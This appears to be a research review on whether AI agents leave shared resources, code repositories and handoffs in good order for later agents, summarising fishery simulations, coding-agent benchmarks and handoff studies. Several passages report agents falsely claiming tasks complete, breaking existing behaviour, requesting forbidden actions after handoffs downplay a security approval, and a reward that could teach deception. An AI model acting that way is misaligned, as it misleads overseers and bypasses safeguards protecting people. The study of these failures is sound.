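| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

Only the calculated agents had a discount factor, so the experiment doesn't show how the language models would respond if later service counted for more. The language models' results resemble those of selfish agents with γ between 0.90 and 0.92, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 in the hardest condition, but didn't help the other two models.

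The same households suffer the later shortages, so they needed only foresight to avoid them. Selfish agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 preserved the reserve. The language models failed at their own assigned goal, which is a different problem from indifference to others.

The calculation also applies to a selfish agent that expects to leave, if γ is the probability that it will still be there in the next round. An agent with γ = 0.95 stays for 20 rounds on average and preserves the reserve, while one with γ = 0.90 stays for 10 and drains it. In the hardest condition, households bought 93–99% of the grid energy they needed to cover shortages in the second half of the run. If four new households had replaced the original four after round 12, the original households would have escaped almost all of the consequences. Draining the reserve would then have been sensible for a selfish household,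 and only care about the new households could have prevented it.

### Harm to someone unnamed or newly arrived

Voting saved the pool for human players, and Rehm (2026) tested it with language models in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Agents in a version of the GovSim fishery wrote laws as computer code and passed them by majority vote. When there was enough fish for everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. The human voters had an easier problem because a fair share left everyone with something, while Rehm's agents sometimes had to decide who would go without.

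One of Rehm's results is relevant to later users even though the agents in the fishery stayed the same. Agents voted on a law that would permanently remove a member from the group. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the member, 8% of votes were in favor. When the removal would happen only in a future crisis and the preview showed no effects, 55% were. The gap persisted when voters saw the complete code, even though most of them described the removal in their own words, so ignorance doesn't fully explain it. The people who will use a kitchen next year are also unnamed, and any harm to them is in the future. If this pattern applies to them, agents may protect them less than they would protect someone they could identify.

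*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests a case in which the harm falls on a later arrival. A language model has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and the server has just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then joins and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places. Giving up places doesn't help the first agent with its own task, so it is better evidence of care than restraint in the fishery. All five models gave up places in some runs. Grok 4.3 did so most often, at a rate 17 percentage points higher than the least generous model.

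However, the newcomer is present and can ask for help, unlike an agent that arrives after the first has gone. Cassel and colleagues also caution that such behavior may come from a general habit of being helpful, not from concern for the other agent. How much a model helps can also depend heavily on whom it thinks it is helping. In a related test about sharing resources, Claude Opus 4.8 helped a GPT-5.5 agent 51% of the time when the researchers labeled that agent as Claude, but helped a Claude agent only 15% of the time when they labeled that agent as GPT-5.5.

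### Successive generations of AI agents

No published experiment seems to give successive groups of language-model agents a single pool that earlier groups can exhaust. Some experiments have "generations", but these inherit strategies rather than a depleted resource. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents donate resources to each other, the best-performing half survive, and new agents learn from the survivors' strategies. The agents' holdings are reset between games, so a greedy generation can pass on bad strategies but can't use up resources that later generations need.

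In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies as code, then simulated users who copied whichever strategies earned most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low. One of the games involves a shared resource that is full at the start of each new game. Total reward in that game is highest if everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything left, so a group that is ideal by this measure leaves nothing for anyone who comes after it.

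Simulated evolution comes closer to real succession. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), agents reproduce in a world that never resets, so each new agent has to live on what earlier ones left. The population grew while resources were plentiful, and the world later settled into a roughly stable state. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger ones eat them without fighting back, which passed the family's food on to the next generation. Only the old agents were harmed, so foresight can't explain this. Selection favors families whose young survive, but it gives an agent no reason to leave anything for strangers.

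A small change to GovSim would provide the missing test. The lake would keep its 100 tons of fish, and the stock would still double each month, but five new agents would replace the old ones every month, knowing they wouldn't return. Researchers could compare their catches with those of agents that stay for all 12 months. Both groups would need the same understanding of how fish regrow, so a model that preserved the lake only when it expected to return would be showing foresight but not care for the agents who come after it.

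## Paired tests of coding agents that inherit earlier agents' work

Software projects already have the kind of succession that the fishery experiments lack. A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. A coding agent, a language model that can edit those files and run commands, makes its changes and stops. The next agent starts from whatever the files then contain, usually with no memory of the earlier session. Nobody resets the repository in between, so a careless change stays until somebody repairs it.

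If agents fail more often late in a project, the later tasks may be harder. A paired test rules this out by running the same later task twice, with the same agent, instructions and tests. One run starts from code that people wrote and the other from code that an agent wrote. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average difference between the runs shows how much the earlier author's work changes the next agent's expected return. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that return to the acting agent's reward. The next agent is often the same model as the acting agent, so the acting agent's abilities should be a good stand-in for the next agent's here.

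### Rewriting code that people had already written

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs with a method called CodeThread. The researchers began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Each task has a real project, a problem to solve and tests that check the solution. The researchers emptied some of the project's functions, leaving only their names and parameters, and had an agent fill them in from a written description. They kept the agent's code only if it passed every test of the project's existing behavior and didn't already solve the task's problem. The same model then worked on that problem twice, once starting from the agent's version of the functions and once from the original human version.

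The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the starting code came from the agent. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models produced usable code in the first step.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
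| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0 |
| All (406) | −6.2 | 0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Most of the exceptions are tiny. Claude gained one task on FeatBench, and GPT-5 gained one on SWE-bench Multilingual. But GPT-5's overall result is a real exception, since it solved 187 of the 406 tasks from each starting point.

Each model also had usable code for some tasks that the others didn't. With those tasks included, the two runs of a pair gave different results 454 times. Only the run from human code succeeded in 292 cases, and only the run from agent code in 162, a net loss of about 5 points for agent code. The researchers ran each condition once, so many of the 454 differences must be due to luck, but luck alone would have split them roughly evenly.

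Patel and colleagues then looked for features that separated the 292 cases from the 162. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of paths through a function, had no detectable effect. But when the agent's code treated bad input or errors differently from the human code, the odds that only the human-code run would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human function might stop with an error if a value is missing, while the agent's function substitutes an empty value and carries on. The old tests don't check for this, but later code may depend on it.

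This explains only part of the loss. A language model reviewed 262 of the failures and attributed 54 of them to such a difference. Even without those 54, the results would still have favored the human code. Another predictor was the larger number of lines the agent added during the second task when it started from agent code, but this could be a symptom of trouble rather than a cause.

### Three real changes in a row

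Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used real sequences of changes instead. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each with three changes in the order the developers made them. The agent gets a short instruction for each change and never sees the tests used to grade its work. It does the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes to confirm that they pass all the accumulated tests, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

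Five coding systems, each with two underlying models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs. The table gives the change in percentage points when agents built on their own work.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
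| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when building on their own earlier work. The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. Chance differences between runs can't account for this, because at the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

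Nearly all of the loss came from code that already failed earlier tests. Agents that inherited such code ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. That figure is low partly because of how success is defined, since passing every test required them to repair a fault that nobody had told them about. But they also did worse on the new task, and that result doesn't depend on the definition.

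In one case, a fault spread from one task to the next. An agent had to let a program read its input from a string. Its code split the string into lines but dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task called for similar behavior elsewhere in the program. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty splitting and failed again.

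Agents copy sound code just as readily. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents choices between two equally valid options, such as storing an identifier as a number or as text. When all the related code used the option that an agent wouldn't have picked by default, the agent followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. One agent's arbitrary choice can therefore become the rule for every agent after it, unless someone leaves written instructions to the contrary.

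### Failed tasks and side effects

"Inherited test failures" often came from agents failing their own task, although the term can suggest that they broke something that used to work. When the second task begins, the only earlier tests are those for the agent's first task, which agents failed about 57% of the time. A more capable agent would leave fewer of these failures even if it had no concern for its successors, because solving its own task would prevent them.

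The runs that started from the developers' code give a better measure of side effects, because everything worked at the start. Agents solved the new task in about 46% of those runs, but they solved it and kept all the earlier tests passing in only 34%. So in roughly a quarter of their successes they also broke something else, which a score based only on the new task would miss.

### Does working agent code still cause trouble?

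The two studies found different effects of inheriting agent code that passes its tests. All the agent code in CodeThread passed, yet building on it lowered the success rate by about 5 points. In SWE-Maintain, agents that inherited such code did 2.7 points better than with the developers' code. The 95% interval, −0.5 to +6.1, excludes a loss as large as CodeThread's. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, since agents that started from human code solved 53% of the tasks in CodeThread and 54% in this part of SWE-Maintain.

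The way the researchers created the first task probably matters most. CodeThread's agents had to rewrite entire functions, and their code was compared with the original human code. The developers who wrote the tests for the next problem were working from that original. If it did something that neither the description nor the old tests mentioned, the agent's version could easily differ and cause a failure later. SWE-Maintain's agents made small changes to programs (the developers' own versions had a median of 17 lines) and could leave the rest alone, so they had fewer opportunities to alter something by accident.

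The later tasks also differed. More than a quarter of those in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier changes, which would dilute any harm. SWE-Maintain also left out pure refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. CodeThread's largest average drop was in refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

CodeThread could have made agent code look worse by discarding cases in which the agent's first step had already solved the next problem. SWE-Maintain discarded such cases too, but there were only ten, and removing them hardly changed the result. CodeThread's filter removed many more, leaving each model with 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks on SWE-bench Verified, though some of the rest must have dropped out because the agent's code didn't work.

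The results may also differ because the studies had no models in common, and SWE-Maintain's are newer. In CodeThread, GPT-5 showed no overall loss while GLM 4.7 lost nearly 10 points, so a different choice of models could have changed the overall result considerably. Both studies ran each condition only once, and SWE-Maintain's finding about working code depends on just 89 pairs whose results differed, 53 in favor of the agent's code and 36 against.

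Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. This is slightly too strong, because the interval for success on the new task alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest loss is possible. Code that passes the tests can also be unsound. In one episode, an agent had to make a scheduling program run under a newer version of Python. The developer had fixed the problem for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code added later relied on the wider fix, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

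Code that works can therefore probably still make the next agent's job harder, especially if the earlier agent rewrote a lot of existing code, but the average loss may be close to zero for small changes. Running both designs with the same models, several times per pair, would do much to settle the question.

### Longer sequences without a human comparison

Three changes are few for a real project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a program from nothing and then extend it through three to eight stages. The agents received each new requirement only when its stage began, and the code was their only record of earlier sessions. Across 36 problems with 196 stages in total, none of the 15 models passed every test for a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict, because an early mistake also counts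 against every later stage. When only the tests for new requirements counted, GPT-5.5 passed at 28.1% of the stages.

The researchers also measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. They score each function f as

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%.

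Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts and over the history of 53% of the 473 human repositories. This comparison isn't paired. The agents were building small programs from scratch and received new demands in quick succession, while many of the human projects were mature. No agent took over a person's code at the same stage either, so the falling success rate could reflect harder requirements, worse code or both. More erosion also doesn't necessarily cause more trouble for the next agent. In CodeThread, complexity didn't predict which starting code would cause a failure, and SWE-Maintain found no link between the complexity of an agent's change and harm to the next task.

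### Evidence from public repositories

Studies of public projects cover far more code and include human successors, but they can't run the same task twice. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects over 13 months. Later changes replaced or removed the two groups' lines at similar rates, but changes meant to fix a fault affected agent code at a 46% higher rate. The burden was about 6% greater for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project accepted without review. Review may catch bad code, or projects that skip it may be careless in other ways.

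Results of this kind depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works autonomously, needed changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That number fell to 3 when the researchers allowed for a single edit often changing many lines of one project. When they compared Devin's code with human code in the same project, they found no difference. They also found that the higher rate of fixes in Xia and Miller's design depends on how one classifies the purpose of each later change.

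Survival is an ambiguous measure. A line of code can last for years because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because everyone is afraid to change it.

Another approach is to compare projects before and after they adopt agents. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, matched adopters with similar projects that hadn't adopted. They estimate that adoption raised warnings from an automatic code checker by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. But in some of the projects, complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, so it may have had another cause. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity rose by 53% after adoption in projects with few or no saved instructions for their AI tools, and by 27% in projects with more. The instructions may have helped, or the teams that wrote them may have been better organised already.

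The best evidence about human successors comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some developers added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. New developers were then randomly assigned the resulting code and extended it without AI. They took about as long and wrote code of similar quality whether or not the code they inherited had been written with AI. The data come from late 2024, when a person still directed most of the work, so they are weak evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

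### What the tests leave out

None of the agents in the paired tests was rewarded for the next agent's success, so in the terms of the considerate reward, their caring coefficient for later agents was zero. The tests therefore measure the harm done when the reward leaves successors out, but not how much of that harm an agent would prevent if its reward included them. An agent might care about its successor and still break something it can't check. To measure the benefit of including successors, researchers would have to add a third run to each pair, starting from the code of an agent with a reason to help its successor.

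One experiment in SlopCodeBench comes close to this. Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid a list of bad habits, such as writing redundant code. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote cleaner code, but neither passed more stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code, so it would have benefited if cleaner code had made later stages much easier. Caring about tidy code is therefore a doubtful substitute for caring whether the next agent succeeds.

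### Training on the next agent's success

Some training methods protect later agents but don't depend on predicting what those agents will do. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code with a reward equal to the fraction of the new checks it passed. On repository tasks, the reward dropped to zero if any test of existing behavior failed. The model improved on five sets of tasks it hadn't trained on. On the tasks it newly solved, it avoided several of its old mistakes, including breaking behavior that should have stayed intact. This reward directly targets the side effects in SWE-Maintain, but it protects only behavior that the existing tests cover.

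Other methods reward code that looks easy to maintain. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes training a model with an automatic quality score. Human experts who didn't know which model had written the code preferred the trained model's output. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses an AI evaluator to inspect and rank solutions that have already passed the tests. These rewards may well save reviewers some work, but it is less clear whether they help the next agent, given how poorly measures of code quality predicted its success.

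Two projects measure how written instructions or notes affect a later coding agent, but neither measures the effect of the code it inherits. *CODESKILL* (2026) trains a model to write reusable instructions and rewards it for how well a separate coding agent performs with them. In *CoReMem*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) run the next task with and without notes from the previous session, starting from the same inherited repository. Their full method raised the success rate on a benchmark of successive tasks from 21.0% to 25.7%, with 17% fewer steps. But the reward trains the agent that reads the notes to use them better, and the agent that wrote the code is not rewarded for leaving the repository in a better state.

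No published method seems to reward a coding agent for how well the next agent does with its code. A paired test could supply that reward. When the acting agent finishes, the training program would run the next task from the repository that agent left, and add α₂ times the result to the acting agent's last reward. Project histories contain many suitable next tasks.

The main obstacle is noise. If the next agent succeeds about half the time, even 100 runs from one repository give a standard error of 5 percentage points, as large as the average losses in these studies. Training could spread the runs over many repositories, but each attempt would still require at least one more complete coding session. Starting with larger harms would take less compute, such as the failing tests in SWE-Maintain, which a program can detect without running a successor.

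## What an agent leaves for the next one to know

An agent can leave a kitchen or a repository in order and still cause the next agent to fail, if that agent doesn't know what has changed. A cook who can't see into closed cupboards will look for the dishes where they used to be, and will lose time if the last cook moved them. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to what agents know or believe that the acting agent's objective doesn't explicitly specify.

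They count only true beliefs as knowledge, so moving the dishes takes away the next cook's knowledge even though the cook's beliefs stay the same. An agent can also create a false belief by giving wrong information or by misleading an onlooker. True beliefs can do harm too. If Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic and an assistant corrects him, he may go there and get infected.

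### The value of a state to someone who sees only part of it

The considerate reward gives the acting agent a bonus based on V(s′), the return the next agent can expect from the terminal state s′. But if the next agent can't see everything, this return also depends on what that agent knows. Suppose the robot has moved the dishes to the corner cupboard. In the same kitchen, a person who saw this might reach the dishes in 6 steps, while one who didn't might need 12.

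Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed so far. What the person does depends on h, and what happens as a result depends on s′. For its last step the robot receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(h, s′)

If the person sees nothing of the robot's work, h is empty and the bonus again depends only on s′. The formula is then the original considerate reward, with value functions calculated for a person with limited sight. If the person watches, the bonus depends on everything the robot did along the way. A table of Q-values for each state and action is no longer enough, because the robot must also track what the person has seen. The experiments avoid this difficulty because the person in them can't observe the robot's actions.

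### Moved dishes, a fallen sign and expired food

One test of the reward used a gridworld kitchen with utensils in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs utensils and dishes to cook a meal, and can then store them in either cupboard. The next person will want either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers the two equally likely.

The table gives the person's extra loss under three versions of the robot's reward. An ∞ means that the person couldn't finish.

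| Robot's reward | Person wants dishes | Person wants utensils | Wants dishes, checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 7 | 0 | ∞ | 10 | 8 |
| Considerate, assumes person sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Considerate, allows for limited sight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with no bonus put everything in the corner cupboard because that was fastest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is easier for the person to reach. Only the robot that allowed for the person's limited sight put each item back where the person would look for it.

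In the wet-floor test, the person can't see the water but can see a warning sign. If the robot takes the shortest path, it knocks the sign over, and the person then slips. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, explains that a robot has no reason to protect the sign if it assumes people can see the water. The robot that allowed for people's limited sight took two extra steps to go around the sign.

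In the last test, an open cupboard door reveals expired food. The person correctly believes there is food in the cupboard, eats it and gets sick. The robot can prevent this by using one step to close the door.

These results required a high caring coefficient. Putting both items back takes the robot four extra steps. Compared with leaving everything in the corner cupboard, it saves the person seven steps half of the time, or 3.5 on average, so a robot with α₂ = 1 wouldn't do it. The researchers used α₂ = 4.01, so the robot valued each of the person's steps about four times as much as its own. The wet-floor and expired-food results are more convincing, because coefficients just above 0.2 and 0.125 would have been enough.

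### Where the method fails

Closing the cupboard protects one person but leaves the expired food for whoever opens the door next. The robot would get the same bonus for throwing the food away, but that would probably take more steps. It could also earn the bonus by deceiving the person, for example by standing a wet-floor sign on dry ground in front of the cupboard. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can't directly penalize false beliefs and discourages them only if they lower the person's return. The reward also doesn't work as well for people whose goal is to find something out, such as where the dishes are.

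Both limitations arise because the method doesn't represent beliefs explicitly, which the researchers name as the first problem to solve. A simple rule to keep people's beliefs stable wouldn't work, because once the robot has moved the dishes, the old belief is wrong. Another problem is deciding which epistemic side effects an agent should avoid when people have conflicting goals and some false beliefs, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy, are socially acceptable. The models of belief also have to become more realistic. In classical logics of belief, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but real people forget things and miss obvious conclusions. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation.

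The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand. For real use, the workshop version proposes sampling many possible goals and training a simulated person with limited sight to pursue each one. This assumes that the robot and the person can do the same things.

### Handoffs that weaken a requirement

The robot could have left a note about the dishes so the person didn't have to search for them. Language-model agents rely heavily on such notes, called handoffs, because the next agent often sees little else of the earlier work.

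Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a requirement survives a handoff. In one of their invented office tasks, an agent has to send a summary outside the company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. One model reads the full record and identifies the problem. Another model then receives a handoff and chooses an action without access to the company's full policy. If the handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, the second model may acknowledge that the approval is missing and still ask to send the summary. This is a very pure epistemic side effect, because only h changes and the approval is missing whatever the handoff contains.

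The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the reviewing model identified the problem in every run. The researchers varied how the handoff presented the problem. They counted the requirement as weakened if the handoff left it out, omitted essential details or reduced it to a caveat.

| Handoff | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| States the requirement directly | 0% | 0% |
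| Shortens the record but keeps its structure | 28% | 0% |
| Cites a similar earlier case | 38% | 24% |
| Fits the requirement into an existing plan | 65% | 29% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76% | 33% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to settle | 77% | 61% |
| Summarizes the record several times | 97% | 32% |

Repeated summaries damaged the requirement most, but they led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. The final action is therefore a poor measure of how much information was lost in the handoff.

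To separate the two, the researchers took 64 handoffs, 95.3% of which had weakened the requirement, and gave each to two versions of the acting model, for 128 runs. The models requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers told the models to check for visible authorization before acting, this fell to 1.6%, or two runs. The handoffs themselves were unchanged, so another agent that reads one without that instruction can still make the mistake.

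The researchers also tried repairing the handoffs by adding four facts: that work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what the agent can safely do meanwhile. The models then recognized the requirement in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and never requested the forbidden action. Without the explicit instruction to stop, they requested it in 7% of runs. Leaving out any one of the other three facts had no effect on forbidden actions.

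These percentages don't estimate how often handoffs go wrong in real offices, because the researchers chose conditions meant to weaken the requirement. They also told the acting models to treat the handoff as authoritative and to carry on if it contained only caveats. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can act safely on a damaged record, in which case a test of its actions alone misses the damage.

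### Successors that repeat or skip steps

The next agent also needs to know how much of the task is finished. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. A cheap model pays the invoice, and then a stronger model takes over. If the stronger model starts over, it may pay twice. If it sees the payment and assumes the task is complete, nobody sends the receipt.

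Deng and colleagues' method writes a contract at the handoff, before the new model proposes anything. The contract lists what is already fixed (this invoice, now paid) and what remains to be done (send the receipt). The new model then plans all the remaining work, on a copy of the environment if one is available. A program rejects the plan if it repeats a finished step or leaves out an obligation in the contract. The agent can change the real environment only after its plan passes, and the program accepts the task as complete only when real receipts confirm each step.

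The researchers tested this on five benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5. The table gives the average success rate and the total spent on the agents' model calls.

| Method after the handoff | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New model simply takes over | 58.9% | $69 |
| With a contract | 62.1% | $47 |
| With a contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45 |
| With a contract, a complete plan and checks | 70.8% | $39 |

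GPT-5.4-mini alone succeeded on 58.5% of the tasks, so bringing in a stronger model without these safeguards gained almost nothing. GPT-5.5 alone succeeded on 69.6%, at a cost of $108. The full method therefore matched GPT-5.5 for about a third of the price.

The most common reason for rejecting a plan was that it left out an obligation, which accounted for 25 of 43 rejections. But the program can only check for what the contract contains, and an audit found that the contracts included 62 of 68 changes that the tasks required. Later checks blocked four of the six tasks whose contracts had omissions, and the agent falsely reported success in the other two.

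The method also preserves the earlier model's accepted choices whether or not they were good. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first model, the result was 5 points lower than the stronger model achieved alone, which suggests that a careful handoff can't fully make up for poor earlier work. The earlier model also has no incentive to act differently, since a separate program produces the contract.

### Progress files and clean states

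Companies that run coding agents have mostly handled this problem by instructing the agent that is about to leave. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes how the company does this with its Claude models. (A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools.) Large projects take many sessions, which Anthropic compares to shifts worked by engineers who arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift.

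Claude tended to fail in two ways. It tried to build the whole program at once and ran out of context partway through, so in the next session it had to guess what a half-built, undocumented feature was for. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the program existed, and declare the job done.

Anthropic's remedy starts with a session in which the agent only sets up the project. The agent writes a script for starting the program, a log called claude-progress.txt, and a list of required features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, this list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at first. The agent also makes a first commit, a saved version of the files that agents in later sessions can inspect. In each later session, an agent makes limited progress, updates the record and leaves the code in a "clean state". Anthropic defines this as code with no major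 bugs, in good order and well documented, so that a developer could start a new feature without first clearing up an unrelated mess.

The feature list does the same job as Deng and colleagues' contract, since an agent can't mistake the project for finished while most of the entries are marked as failing. But an agent that can edit the list can also damage it. According to a summary of a talk from AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's team stored the list in JSON, a structured format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

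Instructions alone weren't enough in a larger project from February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session started with no context, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive documentation and progress files. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to prevent this. These helped the agents check their work, but new features and fixes still often broke things as the program approached the limits of the model's ability.

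A progress file also requires the departing agent to guess what later ones will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that this is hard to know and that discarding information can be irreversible. Its system therefore keeps a complete log of every session outside the model's working memory, which later agents can search. This resembles the methods that preserve an agent's options without predicting its goals. But a log is most useful to an agent that knows what it is missing. If the handoff describes the security approval as a formality, the next agent has little reason to search for the original requirement.

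A separate process can also decide what to keep. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and edits the agents' stored memories. Dreaming can find recurring mistakes that a single agent wouldn't notice.

### Clean-state rules compared with learned care

A designer can tell an agent to leave a clean state, or can add the next agent's expected return to the first agent's reward and let it learn what to leave. The rule is much quicker to check, because a program can confirm in moments whether the tests pass and whether the agent has updated its progress file, while measuring how well the next agent does takes at least one more complete session.

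A rule of always taking a precaution also loses very little when the precaution takes little effort. Suppose that writing a progress note takes one minute and saves the next agent 20. An agent with α₂ = 1 should write the note if the chance that anyone will continue the work is above 5%. If it always writes the note, it wastes only a minute when nobody continues the work.

The rule covers only the needs its author foresaw. A robot told to put everything back will return the dishes to the right cupboard, but it hasn't been told to walk around a wet-floor sign or hide expired food. Someone could add a rule for each case after it goes wrong, but a robot that correctly models a person who can't see water on the floor doesn't need separate rules against knocking the sign over, carrying it away or parking in front of it.

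This advantage depends on where the model of the person comes from. Klassen and colleagues wrote the human policies in their experiments by hand, so they had to foresee that people can't see the water, just as someone writing a rule would. An agent can learn to protect needs that nobody thought of only if it learns from real successors or a realistic simulation of them.

Rules can also outlive their purpose. Anthropic used to restart Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fresh context because the model hurried to finish when it thought it was running out of room. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't hurry this way, so the restarts became "dead weight". Anthropic concluded in March 2026 that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that such assumptions need retesting. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends judgment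 in place of some fixed rules. One of the old rules was to write no comments in code by default. That may keep files short, but it could also leave the next agent without an explanation it needs.

An agent can also follow a rule without helping the next agent. A program that checked only whether a handoff mentioned every missing approval would accept a handoff that called the approval a formality. The next agent would then request the forbidden action, so a reward based on that agent's behavior could reveal the problem.

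But this reward fails if the next agent has learned to guard against bad handoffs. When Sun and colleagues' models were told to check for authorization, they requested the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, so an agent rewarded for their success would have almost no reason to write better handoffs. A rule that every handoff must state which actions are forbidden until someone approves them would still catch handoffs that leave this out.

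The reward also depends on what counts as success for the next agent. If the next agent is rewarded for sending the summary before the deadline, playing down the missing approval in the handoff increases that agent's return. The acting agent would then learn to weaken the requirement to help its successor, at the risk of harming the people the security review was meant to protect.
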